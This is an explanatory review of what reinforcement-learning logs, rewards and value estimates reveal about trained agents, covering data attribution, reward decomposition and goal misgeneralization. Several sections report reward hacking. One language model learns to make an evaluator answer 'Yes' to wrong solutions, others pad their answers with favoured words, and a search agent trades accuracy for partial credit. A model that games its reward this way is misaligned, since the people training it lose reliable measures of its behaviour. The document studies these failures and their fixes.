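Nautiyal found one result that held on all three seeds. The gradient at the planted word alone had a positive cosine similarity (0.23, 0.11 and 0.30) with a target gradient taken from places where the model had written the word in its own answers. When he instead built the target by placing the word at the start of a reply, the cosines were −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11. A long answer evidently obscures the signal from a few tokens, and a target built in the wrong context may miss it.

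This is promising, but the planted word is a single token, and some of the similarity may come from comparing gradients for the same token. Behaviours such as flattery are spread over a whole answer and might leave no comparable signal. The study also has only one author and uses one small model and one planted word, which a text search would find immediately. Its controls are still worth copying: a ranking by gradient length, a fluency baseline, and several seeds and sets of answers.

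### Retraining without the suspected records

The most direct test is to remove the suspected records, train again and see whether the behaviour disappears. Nautiyal did this in an earlier, closely matched setup where the bonus applied throughout training. Removing the answers that had received the bonus lowered the share of test prompts that produced the planted word by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on the three seeds. Removing the same number of other answers at random made no difference on any seed. This is good evidence that the bonus answers strengthened the behaviour, although the smallest drop was three responses out of 20. Even without the bonus answers, the model on seed 0 still wrote the word about 65% of the time, probably because of the ten supervised examples. Unlike a similarity score, retraining can show how much of a behaviour the suspected records account for.

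Testing every experience separately, by retraining the agent without it, takes a lot of compute. *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?* (2024) puts the total at about I² training iterations for an agent that collects one experience per iteration over I iterations. For a run of 10,000 iterations, that is about 100 million. The effect of removing a single experience is also hard to measure, because chance differences between training runs can be much larger. A practical compromise is to select a group of experiences using a score that takes little compute, retrain without that group, and compare the result with a control run that leaves out a random group of the same size.

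Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, show that tracing behaviour back to training data can work well when the dataset is fixed. They studied OLMo 2, a language model trained on 378,341 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The model sometimes complied with harmful requests if the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. They compared the model's internal activations to rank the pairs by their likely contribution to this behaviour, then retrained the model without the top 30,000. This reduced the rate of harmful answers by about 62%, while swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs instead reduced it by 78%. In online reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers it generates itself, so removing data also changes what it later trains on, and comparing the original and retrained models measures all of these later effects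 too.

#### Replaying the log of a small driving agent

An exact version of the test takes little compute when an agent stores its Q-values in a table. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) recorded every update of a simulated driving agent and replayed the log without selected experiences. In one state, the agent steered left and braked instead of driving straight on with the throttle open. They traced this choice to a single step in episode 435, when driving straight on from that state took the car off the road.

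With that experience in the log, steering left was worth 6.14 more than driving straight on. Without it, driving straight on was worth 1.49 more. With the experience kept but its penalty deleted, steering left was still worth 0.48 more. The agent's choice therefore depended on the experience as a whole, though the penalty accounted for most of the margin.

The tests covered 47 decisions, each made shortly before an agent trained on an edited log failed. In every case, removing or neutralizing a small group of bad experiences changed the choice, and for 25 decisions one experience was enough. But some of the choices were already close, and removing ordinary experiences from the same state also changed 6 of the 26 decisions where this was possible. A replay also keeps all the other experiences unchanged, whereas in a real second run, an agent that had not left the road in episode 435 might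 have done so in episode 436.

#### Goblins in ChatGPT

Developers of large models may find what caused a behaviour without scoring gradients. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Engineers then compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same training tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for the answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

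The habit also spread to answers given without the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI found many creature words among the examples used for later supervised training. It says the model's own answers were returning as training data in a loop. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered the data, but it does not report retraining a copy of the model that differs only in the reward, so how much the reward contributed is unknown. Ranking individual training records would probably have returned thousands of answers about goblins. The engineers instead compared how the reward scored similar answers, which showed them why it favoured the ones about goblins.

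## What rewards and value estimates show

A reward curve shows how much reward the agent collected, but not which of its answers or actions the reward favoured. Value estimates add a forecast of future reward from the agent's critic. If the reward has several parts, a separate forecast for each part can come quite close to explaining a choice.

### Aim, reward, return and value estimate

In Lunar Lander, the designer wants the agent to land a spacecraft in the middle of a landing zone using little fuel. The software cannot measure this goal directly, so the designer writes a reward formula. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) lists its components: a reward for landing, penalties for crashing and for using the engines, and smaller rewards for staying upright, approaching the centre, moving slowly and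 touching down on both legs. The return is the sum of these rewards, and the value estimate is the critic's prediction of that sum.

One of these quantities can be high while another is low. If the reward formula gives too much weight to staying upright, a craft that never lands might get a high return. A critic might also predict a high return for a craft that is about to crash. The "episode reward" in a log is usually the undiscounted return for a whole episode, so it measures the designer's aim only as well as the formula does.

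### What a rising reward curve establishes

A rising reward curve is good evidence that the agent's behaviour now scores better under the reward function in the states it visits. In the cart-pole task, the reward counts the steps for which the pole stays up, so the curve shows nearly everything people want to know about performance. Reward curves in other tasks need more careful interpretation.

One problem with average reward is that it combines different kinds of episodes. Suppose an agent solves 80% of easy mazes and 20% of hard ones. If the share of easy mazes in a batch grows from a half to three quarters, the average rises from 50% to 65%, although the agent has learned nothing. The average can also hide a decline. If the shares stay equal while the agent improves from 80% to 100% on easy mazes and falls from 20% to 10% on hard ones, the average rises from 50% to 55%.

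The training score can lag behind accuracy on held-out questions. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) found a delay of roughly 50 to 100 steps. Verma advises engineers to measure this delay in their own runs before they stop one because its reward is flat.

#### Partial credit in a search agent

Partial credit can reward an agent for doing the easier parts of a task. Verma trained a small language model to answer questions with a search tool. The reward had five components: the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one (F1, from 0 to 1), a bonus for answers supported by the retrieved text, and penalties for frequent searches, repeated searches and malformed tool calls. Each component counted even when the answer was wrong.

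If the bonus has a weight of 0.5 and we ignore the penalties, an agent that is right 40% of the time and supports 20% of its answers earns an average reward of 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. An agent that is right 20% of the time and supports 80% of its answers averages 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, so it earns more reward despite being half as accurate.

Held-out accuracy also fell in Verma's run, from an average of 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9% at step 1,000, while the training score climbed to about 0.50. (Verma's text places the split between reward and accuracy at step 1,302, but the accompanying table shows it by step 1,000.) The run collapsed at step 1,302, with answers running into the length limit. Doubling the limit did not prevent another collapse at step 1,416.

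Verma then multiplied the other four components by F1 · σ(F1), where σ is the logistic function. This factor is 0 for a completely wrong answer and 0.73 for a perfect one. In the example above, if right and wrong answers are equally likely to have support, the averages become 0.43 and 0.26, so the more accurate agent now scores higher. Verma reports that this stopped the model from raising its reward at the expense of accuracy. However, the factor also removes the penalties for completely wrong answers, so a completely wrong answer after twenty searches is penalized no more than one after a single search.

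### When a learned reward rises and quality falls

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the intended task. It is a particular risk when the reward comes from a preference model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) document two cases from Sword Health, a health company, in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps to reply as a clinical counsellor, using a preference model based on psychologists' judgements. In a separate run, they trained the model to write short stories, using a preference model based on readers' choices.

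In both runs the reward kept rising, but scores on outside benchmarks peaked and then fell. Baldo and colleagues repeated the training with a method that adds penalties. Every five steps, another language model reads a sample of answers with their reward scores and looks for undesirable habits that the reward seems to encourage. A judge model then checks all new answers for these habits, and each habit it finds lowers the reward.

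| Task and training | Preference-model score, late in training | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, preference model only | 1.00 | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 0.92 | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, preference model only | 12.19 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with penalties | 10.93 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

On both tasks, the model with the lower preference score did better on the outside benchmark (MindEval for counselling, EQ-Bench for stories). These benchmarks also only estimate quality, but they were not part of the training reward.

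The benchmarks revealed the decline, and simple counts showed how the model's answers had changed. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. By the end of training, almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A preference model scores one answer at a time, so it cannot detect that thousands of answers share an opening or a theme.

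The penalties also provide some causal evidence. In training with penalties, replies beginning with "Okay" at first spread as they had without penalties, until the penalty for that opening took effect. This suggests that the reward was sustaining the habit, which a reward curve could not have shown.

#### Comparing with the model before training

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares each trained model with its starting point, because a low score after training does not show that training caused the problem. The models had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones. One reward scored only the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusals.

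With this reward, the smallest, 2-billion-parameter model's reward kept rising while its answers got worse. A much larger model, acting as judge, rated the answers an average of 0.98 points lower on a ten-point scale than those from before reinforcement learning, and classed 42.6% of them as reward hacking. For a 32-billion-parameter model, that share was 18.3%, but 54.9% of its answers were still worse than before. In a separate test on questions about charts, a reward for format alone rose by a factor of 4.7, while accuracy rose by a factor of 1.1.

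Yao and colleagues also propose the newly rewarded failure rate, which is the share of reward hacking among answers that earn more reward than the starting model's answer to the same question. In several settings this rate was higher than the share of reward hacking among all answers, and they conclude that training creates new failures. The measure doesn't quite establish that, because it doesn't rule out that the starting model's answer was also a failure. The direct comparison of quality before and after training is better evidence.

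#### Logging the parts of a reward separately

When a reward has several parts, logging them separately can reveal a fault that doesn't show in the total. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to judge answers and write critiques of them. Late in training, its reward for the critiques rose while its reward for the final judgement fell, because it was writing the same critique over and over.

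A single reward gives no such warning, so engineers need another check. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model was rewarded based on an evaluator's answers to questions about its solutions. The model eventually learned to make the evaluator answer "Yes" to wrong solutions, and its accuracy fell sharply as the reward rose. Supplying the true answers for 1% of the prompts prevented this drop in accuracy.

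### RLInspect's volatility and risk-reward ratio

RLInspect also reports the volatility of rewards, which is their standard deviation σ, and a "risk-reward ratio", σ/μ, where μ is the mean reward per episode. Kalra and colleagues take high volatility as a sign of an inconsistent reward signal that may make the agent unstable, and a high ratio as a sign that the agent takes larger risks for the same reward.

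Volatility mixes the randomness of the environment with that of the agent. Consider three agents that pull one lever per episode:

| Agent | Mean reward | Volatility | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pulls a lever that pays 0 or 10 with equal chance | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Picks at random between a lever that always pays 0 and one that always pays 10 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Picks at random between two levers that always pay 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

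The first two agents have identical figures, although one always makes the same choice and the other chooses at random. The agent with zero volatility also chooses at random. To separate randomness in the agent's choices from randomness in the rewards, an engineer could repeat episodes with the same choices and see how much the reward still varies.

Volatility can still help check whether training is healthy. In Kalra and colleagues' cart-pole run, it rose as performance dropped, between about episodes 650 and 670. Since the reward in this task counts steps, the rise shows only that the episodes varied more in length. It does not establish their suggestion that the model was facing more uncertainty.

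Another problem is that the ratio depends on where the designer sets the zero of the reward scale. Suppose episodes last exactly 100 steps and the total reward has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so the ratio is 0.5. If the designer adds 0.08 to the reward at every step, each episode's total rises by 8. The mean becomes 10 and the standard deviation stays at 1, so the ratio falls to 0.1. Every policy's return rises by the same amount, so the best choices don't change. If episodes varied in length, the extra reward could change the agent's choices by making longer episodes more attractive. The ratio is also undefined when the mean is zero and negative when the mean is negative, as with the −227 in the Stable-Baselines3 log.

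Even with a fixed zero, the ratio would not measure the agent's attitude to risk. Ordinary Q-learning estimates average returns, so it is indifferent between a certain 5 and an even chance of 0 or 10. If the gamble pays 0 or 12, the trained agent takes it and has a ratio of 1. If the gamble pays 0 or 8, the agent takes the certain 5 and has a ratio of 0. Judged by the ratio, the same learning rule looks reckless in the first case and cautious in the second. A better test would offer the agent choices between options with equal averages and different spreads.

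RLInspect removes outliers before it analyses rewards. This makes the averages steadier but could hide the rare disasters that matter most when judging risk.

### What explained variance measures

Explained variance is the usual summary of how well value estimates match returns. With G for the returns and V for the estimates,

explained variance = 1 − Var(G − V) / Var(G)

Suppose four states have returns of 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the critic predicts 12, 18, 33 and 37. The returns have a variance of 125 and the errors a variance of 6.5, so the explained variance is 1 − 6.5/125, or about 0.95. If every prediction were exactly 100 too high, the errors would not vary and the explained variance would be 1. Detecting such a constant error requires checking the average error as well.

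Explained variance can also be low when the estimates are good. If two states have returns of 99 and 101, and the critic predicts 101 and 99, each estimate is off by about 2%. But the explained variance is 1 − 4/1 = −3, because the returns hardly vary. This can happen when the agent has nearly mastered a task.

Comparing predicted and actual returns over the course of an episode is often more informative than this summary. MacGlashan and colleagues did this for a Lunar Lander agent, separately for each component of the reward. Near the end of an episode, the prediction for the landing reward stayed flat while the actual discounted return kept changing. This happened because the simulator gave the landing reward many steps after touchdown. The agent's input did not change during the delay, so the critic could not predict how soon the reward would come. The predictions improved markedly when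 the input also included the time since the craft had stopped moving.

### Whether the critic selects the action

The connection between a value estimate and the agent's choices depends on the algorithm:

| Algorithm | What it estimates | How the estimate affects actions |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | The return for each action | The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from random exploration |
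| Soft Actor-Critic | The return for a given action | Training adjusts a separate policy network towards actions with high estimates |
| PPO | The return from the state as a whole | Training uses it as a baseline for computing advantages |
| GRPO | Nothing | – |

PPO uses its critic only during training, so deleting it afterward wouldn't change how the agent acts. The critic also gives each state a single value, which doesn't compare the available actions. For the leaning pole in the first section, a perfect critic would output 60, which doesn't show that pushing right is worth 62 and pushing left is worth 52.

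The critic still influences which actions the policy learns to choose. If it overestimates the value of the leaning-pole state as 70, a push to the right that returns 62 gets an advantage of −8, and training on that sample makes the push less likely even though it is the better action. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that the link between expectations and decisions is weaker in methods that train the policy on actual returns.

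Inaccurate value predictions may also have little effect on behaviour. In Lunar Lander, the reward for crashing is never positive, yet the critic's prediction of it often rose above zero once the agent had learned to land. When MacGlashan and colleagues forced this prediction to stay negative, the agent learned the task no better.

### Reward decomposition

The best case for explaining choices through rewards comes from agents that keep a separate value estimate for each component of the reward. If the reward is a sum of components, so is the expected return:

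Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₘ(s, a)

The agent adds up the component values for each action and takes the action with the highest total. Suppose a driving agent behind a lorry can overtake or stay where it is. Its reward has components for speed, for changing lanes and for collisions:

| Component | Overtake | Stay behind | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 9 | 4 | +5 |
| Lane changes | 3 | 2 | +1 |
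| Collisions | −6 | −2 | −4 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | +2 |

The agent overtakes because it expects the gain in speed to outweigh the greater risk of a collision. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* calls the differences in the last column a reward difference explanation. A minimal sufficient explanation shortens this to the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here that set contains only speed, because its advantage of 5 is greater than the total disadvantage of 4. Without the speed component, the agent would stay behind the lorry, since the totals would be −3 for overtaking and 0 for staying. It would still overtake, by 3 to 2, if only the lane-change component were removed.

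This is a much stronger basis for an explanation than a reward curve because it concerns one state, compares the chosen action with an alternative, and uses the numbers that determine the choice. But the largest component doesn't necessarily determine which action the agent chooses. If the agent also expected 50 points for staying on the road whichever action it took, that component would be by far the largest but would make no difference to the choice.

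#### Measuring a component's influence

MacGlashan and colleagues extend the idea to Soft Actor-Critic, which they use for tasks with continuous actions, such as setting engine thrust. They measure a component's influence by removing it from the total and computing how much this changes the preferred adjustment to the action. A component that is large but nearly the same for all actions has little influence.

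They used this measure on a simulated two-legged robot that had to cross obstacles. Early in training, the penalty for falling had far more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the critic expected almost no forward reward. This suggested that the critic's forecast of a large penalty was keeping the robot still. To test this, they cut the penalty's weight to 1% of its full value and gradually raised it back. Over ten trials, the robot moved forward significantly more in early training. The result is good evidence that the measure had identified an obstacle to learning, though lowering the weight of a component with little influence would be a useful control.

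#### Limits of the component values

The method needs a reward with meaningful parts. If a language model gets 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, its reward has no parts to separate. Component values also don't show which input features led to the forecast. In the lorry example, they would not show whether the agent expects a collision because of an oncoming car or a shadow on the road. And they estimate future rewards under the current policy, so removing a component from the total does not show what the agent would do after retraining without it.

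How the agent learns the components matters too. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022), the agents learn each component's estimate from a separate target. The speed estimate, for example, is calculated as if every later action will be the best one for speed, even though the agent will weigh speed against safety. The agent still chooses its action using the sum of the estimates, so the display correctly shows which components led to the choice, but it may be wrong about what will happen next.

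### Whether people understand reward displays

Researchers usually show each component's value as a bar. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested such bars on 124 people without training in AI. The participants watched an agent play a small strategy game and predicted its move at 14 points. After each prediction, one group saw reward bars, another saw saliency maps, a third saw both, and a control group saw only the move and its result.

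People who had seen bars, with or without maps, did significantly better than people who had not when asked afterwards to describe how the agent worked. However, only the group with both displays clearly did better than the control group. Predictions varied greatly between situations. At three of the 14 points, the group with both displays was the least accurate and the control group the most accurate, apparently because the extra information was overwhelming.

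The bars showed that the agent predicted heavy penalties for damaging friendly units even when it was attacking enemies. It had learned its value estimates while taking random actions, some of which hit friendly units, and those estimates still included the accidents after the random actions had stopped. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed this peculiarity.

Septon and colleagues asked people to work out which reward components an agent prioritized. After excluding careless participants, they had 127 people in a motorway simulation study and 159 in a Pac-Man study. Reward bars significantly improved the answers in both, but did not make people noticeably more confident or satisfied than videos of the agent did. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have favored the bars, because they display almost exactly what participants had to name.

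Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, combined the bars with videos of what would have happened if the agent had taken its second-best action. In the first study, each of 115 people saw one type of display. In the second, 49 people saw all three types of explanation. The table gives the share of correct answers about which of two components an agent cared about more:

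| Display | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the agent's behaviour only | 31% | – |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Videos of the alternative | 42% | 40% |
| Bars and videos | 64% | 63% |

The combined display did best in both studies, although 53% of the people in the second study ranked it last. The videos may not account for all of the improvement, because the combined display showed bars for both the chosen action and the alternative, while people who saw only bars got them for the chosen action alone. As the lorry example shows, the difference between two actions explains a choice, so the second set of bars might have helped even without a video.

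Splitting expected rewards by time has worked less well than splitting them by type. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained Ms. Pac-Man agents with four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. They asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from various displays. When the display showed the rewards the agent expected at each of the next 40 steps, people were right 34.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

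Most of that small advantage came from the agent that tried to lose a life. It was the only one with negative rewards, so people could identify its goal from the sign alone, and they did so 50.5% of the time. For the other three goals they did little better than chance. Short videos of the agent in similar situations during training worked better, at 53.0%. With the reward display, people who said they were very confident were right 35.5% of the time, hardly more than the average for that display.

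## Agents that train alike and pursue different goals

Towers and colleagues gave their Ms. Pac-Man agents four different rewards, so they knew in advance which goal each agent had. Engineers usually use only one reward and have to find out what the agent has learned to seek. If two agents earn the same reward throughout training but seek different things elsewhere, engineers cannot tell them apart by that reward. Only evidence can settle whether such agents occur in practice and whether another training signal distinguishes them.

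### Goal misgeneralization and loss of competence

An agent can fail in a new environment because it no longer acts competently or because it competently pursues the wrong goal. In the second case, called goal misgeneralization, the agent earns little reward because it pursues a goal that fit the training rewards about as well as the intended one did.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. In the video game CoinRun, the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which was at the right-hand end of every training level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and skilfully continued to the end of the level. An agent that had lost its competence would have died or got stuck.

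Langosco and colleagues also devised a way to measure the distinction and tested it in a small grid. Their method compares two explanations of a policy's path: that it was heading for some particular square, or that it had no goal. A policy that went to the target's old location had a probability above 99.9% of being goal-directed, compared with 7% for a policy that had memorized one route and moved at random elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a behavioural test instead. If an agent behaves the same way when it is guaranteed to get the coin, it did not intend to get the coin. The standard CoinRun agent fails this test, while an agent trained with coins in many places passes.

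The critic's value estimates did not reveal the CoinRun agent's goal either. On 950 game images, they were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The policy's goal was closer to "move right" than to "reach the final wall", the goal those estimates suggest. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. Policy and critic can differ like this because PPO uses the critic only during training.

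### Over 1,000 agents in a simple maze

In another of these experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently because it had learned the colour and not the shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, questioned this result because the software shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which made the lines invisible in about half of the mazes and the gems in only a fifth.

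They therefore built a simpler version, with a 5 × 5 maze, no dead ends and objects in pure colours. A training run now took about 40 minutes on a GPU instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes. Within each experiment, only the random seed differed between agents. The seed determined the network's initial weights and the training mazes, so the experiments can't show which of the two caused the agents to behave differently.

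In each test, an agent faced 1,000 new mazes with two objects each. Ramanauskas and Şimşek recorded which object it reached first and, to check its competence, how many steps it took. A trained agent needs about 4 steps on average, and a random one needs 96. An agent can step on one object by accident while heading for the other. To estimate how often this happens, the researchers tested an agent with a yellow line and an invisible object, and it stepped on the invisible one about 20% of the time. They therefore counted a share of 80% as a full preference. The 20% estimate is rough because it comes from a single agent.

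The table shows five of the tests, each with 100 agents:

| Goal in training | Background | Choice in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line | Textured | Red line or yellow gem | Most agents strongly preferred the gem, several had no preference |
| Yellow line | Textured | Green line or yellow gem | Many preferred the line, others the gem |
| Yellow line | Textured | Blue line or yellow gem | Some agents lost their competence |
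| Yellow line | Black | Red line or green line | Roughly even split, many without a strong preference |
| Red line | Black | Yellow line or red gem | Roughly even split |

The second row is the clearest case of goal misgeneralization that depends on chance. Most of these agents remained competent, but some consistently pursued the line and others the gem.

#### Preferences and colour channels

Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how computers store colour. The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either channel, and nothing in training favours one over the other. An agent that uses the red channel can't detect a green line, so it goes for the yellow gem. An agent that uses the green channel can detect both objects and prefers the line, presumably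 because the line has the right shape. Blue lines are invisible in both channels, which fits the loss of competence in the third row.

They tested this on the agents trained with black backgrounds. An agent that relies on green should choose a green line over a red one, and also a yellow gem over a red line, because it cannot detect the red line in either test. The two preferences were positively correlated, which is good evidence that the channel matters, but one accounts for only 56% of the variation in the other (R² = 0.56). One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as if it had learned something about both colour and shape.

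The last row of the table is harder to explain. A pure red line on black is visible only in the red channel, so these agents could only use that channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected them all to generalize alike, but the agents split roughly evenly, and the paper does not establish why.

#### One agent in 512

They also trained 512 agents to find a white line, which is visible in all three colour channels, and compared their choices in 11 tests. Only one of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Another clearly preferred purple lines and did worse than a random agent when both lines had a single pure colour. Two others did not prefer the white line to a yellow one, apparently because they ignored the blue channel.

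The researchers searched for oddities, so finding some isn't surprising. But each test used 1,000 mazes, so a strong preference is unlikely to be a measurement error. If one agent in 512 has a certain preference, a team that trains 100 agents has only about an 18% chance of producing at least one agent with it.

### What the logs of these agents could have shown

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained the agents for 10 million steps to make sure that they all converged, but they publish no reward curves, entropies or gradients. Their results are direct evidence about the agents' competence. They are also fairly direct evidence about reward, because the only reward was 10 points for reaching the goal. The agents' entropy and gradients can only be inferred.

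A thought experiment supports that inference. It involves swapping the red-channel and green-channel weights in the first layer of a trained agent's network. A yellow line on black has the same values in both channels. If the walls and the mouse that represents the agent did too, the altered network would give the same output as the original for every training image. Its entropy, rewards, value estimates and gradient norm would be unchanged, but its preference between a red and a green line would be reversed. The two-door example has the same structure, with colour and position in place of the two colour channels.

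In the real mazes the symmetry may be imperfect. Agents that preferred the red line lost some competence, while those that preferred the green one did not. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect that the colours of the walls or the mouse caused this difference. A training log might therefore contain some trace of the channel an agent uses. One could test this by saving the logs of 100 such runs, measuring each agent's preferences afterwards, and checking whether the logs predict those preferences for runs left out of the analysis. At 40 minutes per run, training would take about 67 GPU hours.

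### Training on levels that separate the goals

One reply is that the training levels were too uniform. If some levels reward the intended goal and not its rival, the two kinds of agent no longer earn the same reward. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found much less goal misgeneralization when only 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level, and the agent then collected coins anywhere.

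Other tasks need a larger share of levels in which the intended goal and the rival goal lead to different behavior. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents on three maze tasks and varied this share. In one task, a mouse has to find cheese that is usually in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" is the rival goal. Ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. A task with keys and chests also needed about 10%, and a third task needed 1%.

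An engineer could miss the problem because it may barely lower the average return. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of the mazes. A policy that always goes to the corner can lose at most 1 on each of those mazes, so its average return is at most 0.01 below the best possible. Random variation between batches could easily hide that gap. A separate average for those mazes would reveal it, but only an engineer who already suspects that the corner matters would be likely to compute one.

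Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoid the need for that suspicion by using regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets. Their methods repeatedly train the agent on the levels with the highest regret. If the agent ignores the cheese, its regret is high on levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so it trains on those levels more and more. In theory this is enough, because they prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average return is within ε of the best on any mix of the available levels.

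The results depended on how well the software estimated regret. Given the exact best return for each level, the most flexible method avoided goal misgeneralization in all three tasks, even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals. Usually nobody knows the best return, so the software substitutes the highest return the agent has achieved on that level. In the task with keys and chests, agents rarely did well by chance on the levels that separate the goals, so the software estimated low regret there. With those estimates, the same method did worse than ordinary training.

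Regret on individual levels can therefore reveal a wrong goal without anyone having to guess that goal first. Levels that are too hard also produce high regret, so an engineer still has to look at what the agent does on them. The method also requires levels where pursuing each goal leads to different behavior, or a way to generate such levels, and the reward on them must be correct. In the yellow line example, the designer would first have to decide whether a red line or a yellow gem should count as the goal.

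### Signals that differ when rewards agree

A second reply is that rewards are a crude measure, and a finer signal might distinguish agents that earn the same reward. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this in a grid without inner walls. The cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of the training episodes and at a random location in the rest. Training typically went through three phases. At first the agent moved up or left at random. Then it headed for the top left corner, passing through the cheese if that was on the way. Finally, it went directly to the cheese.

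If the cheese is in the corner, the agent plays perfectly in both of the last two phases, so rewards on those levels cannot distinguish them. Elliott and colleagues therefore used the local learning coefficient, a measure of a policy's complexity. To estimate it, they nudge the network's parameters at random around their current values and compute

nβ × (average regret of the nudged networks − regret of the original)

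where nβ is a constant that also controls how strongly the procedure favours low regret. A high figure means that few nearby settings of the parameters work equally well.

On levels with the cheese in the corner, the coefficient averaged 103 in the second phase and 246 in the third, over 23 runs. It changed when the agent's goal changed, even though the agent was already perfect on those levels. The length of the weight vector, a much simpler measure, rose steadily throughout training without such steps.

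But the estimates varied widely, with standard deviations of 34 and 149 in the two phases, so a single estimate would often not show which phase an agent was in. The comparison is also between stages of the same run, not between finished agents with different goals. The coefficient reflects complexity, so it can separate two goals only if one requires a more complex policy than the other. It would be identical for the two-door agents, because the same nudge would change their training rewards by the same amount. Exchanging the red and green weights would not change it either, if the training images look the same in both channels.

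#### Entropy where the goals come apart

Entropy may fail to reveal a wrong goal even when that goal conflicts with the intended one. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent with the wrong goal ask an expert agent for the next move whenever it was unsure. They tried five measures of uncertainty, including entropy and the probability of the top action, with thresholds based on the agent's training levels. They tested the agent on 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins.

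Asking for help raised the score with all five measures, but asking at random moments worked significantly better than any of them. The agent rarely asked when it reached a misplaced coin. It mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin. An engineer could have seen from the high entropy at the wall that something was wrong, but only after the agent had missed the coin.

This is probably because the agent had hardly learned to detect coins. Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers on the test levels to decide when to call the expert. The helper given the game image called the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was visible and never when there was none. The helper given only the agent's internal features called the expert less often with a coin visible (6.1%) than without one (13.4%). If the agent's network barely detects the coin, a misplaced coin has little effect on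 the agent's action probabilities, and therefore on their entropy.

### Predicting the goal from the training recipe

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, predict an agent's goals before testing it, using a description of its training rather than its logs. They trained 298 agents to find objects of a certain shape and colour in mazes, either in one stage or in two stages with different objects. They then had each agent choose between the objects in each of 276 pairs. The choices were fairly consistent, as a single score per object, fitted to three quarters of an agent's choices, correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 90% of the remaining pairs.

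Their model gives each feature a value, and an object is worth the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises its total to a fixed level, and the features that the network picks up most easily get the largest share of the increase. Suppose the level is 4 and shape gets three times the share of colour. After training on a red cross, "cross" is worth 3 and "red" is worth 1. If the agent is then offered a blue cross and a red ring and reaches one of them, the probability that it chooses the cross is 1 / (1 + e^−(3 − 1)), or 88%. If it then trains on a black cross, the total needs to rise only from 3 to 4, so "black" gets 0.25. Without the earlier training on the red cross, "black" would have got 1.

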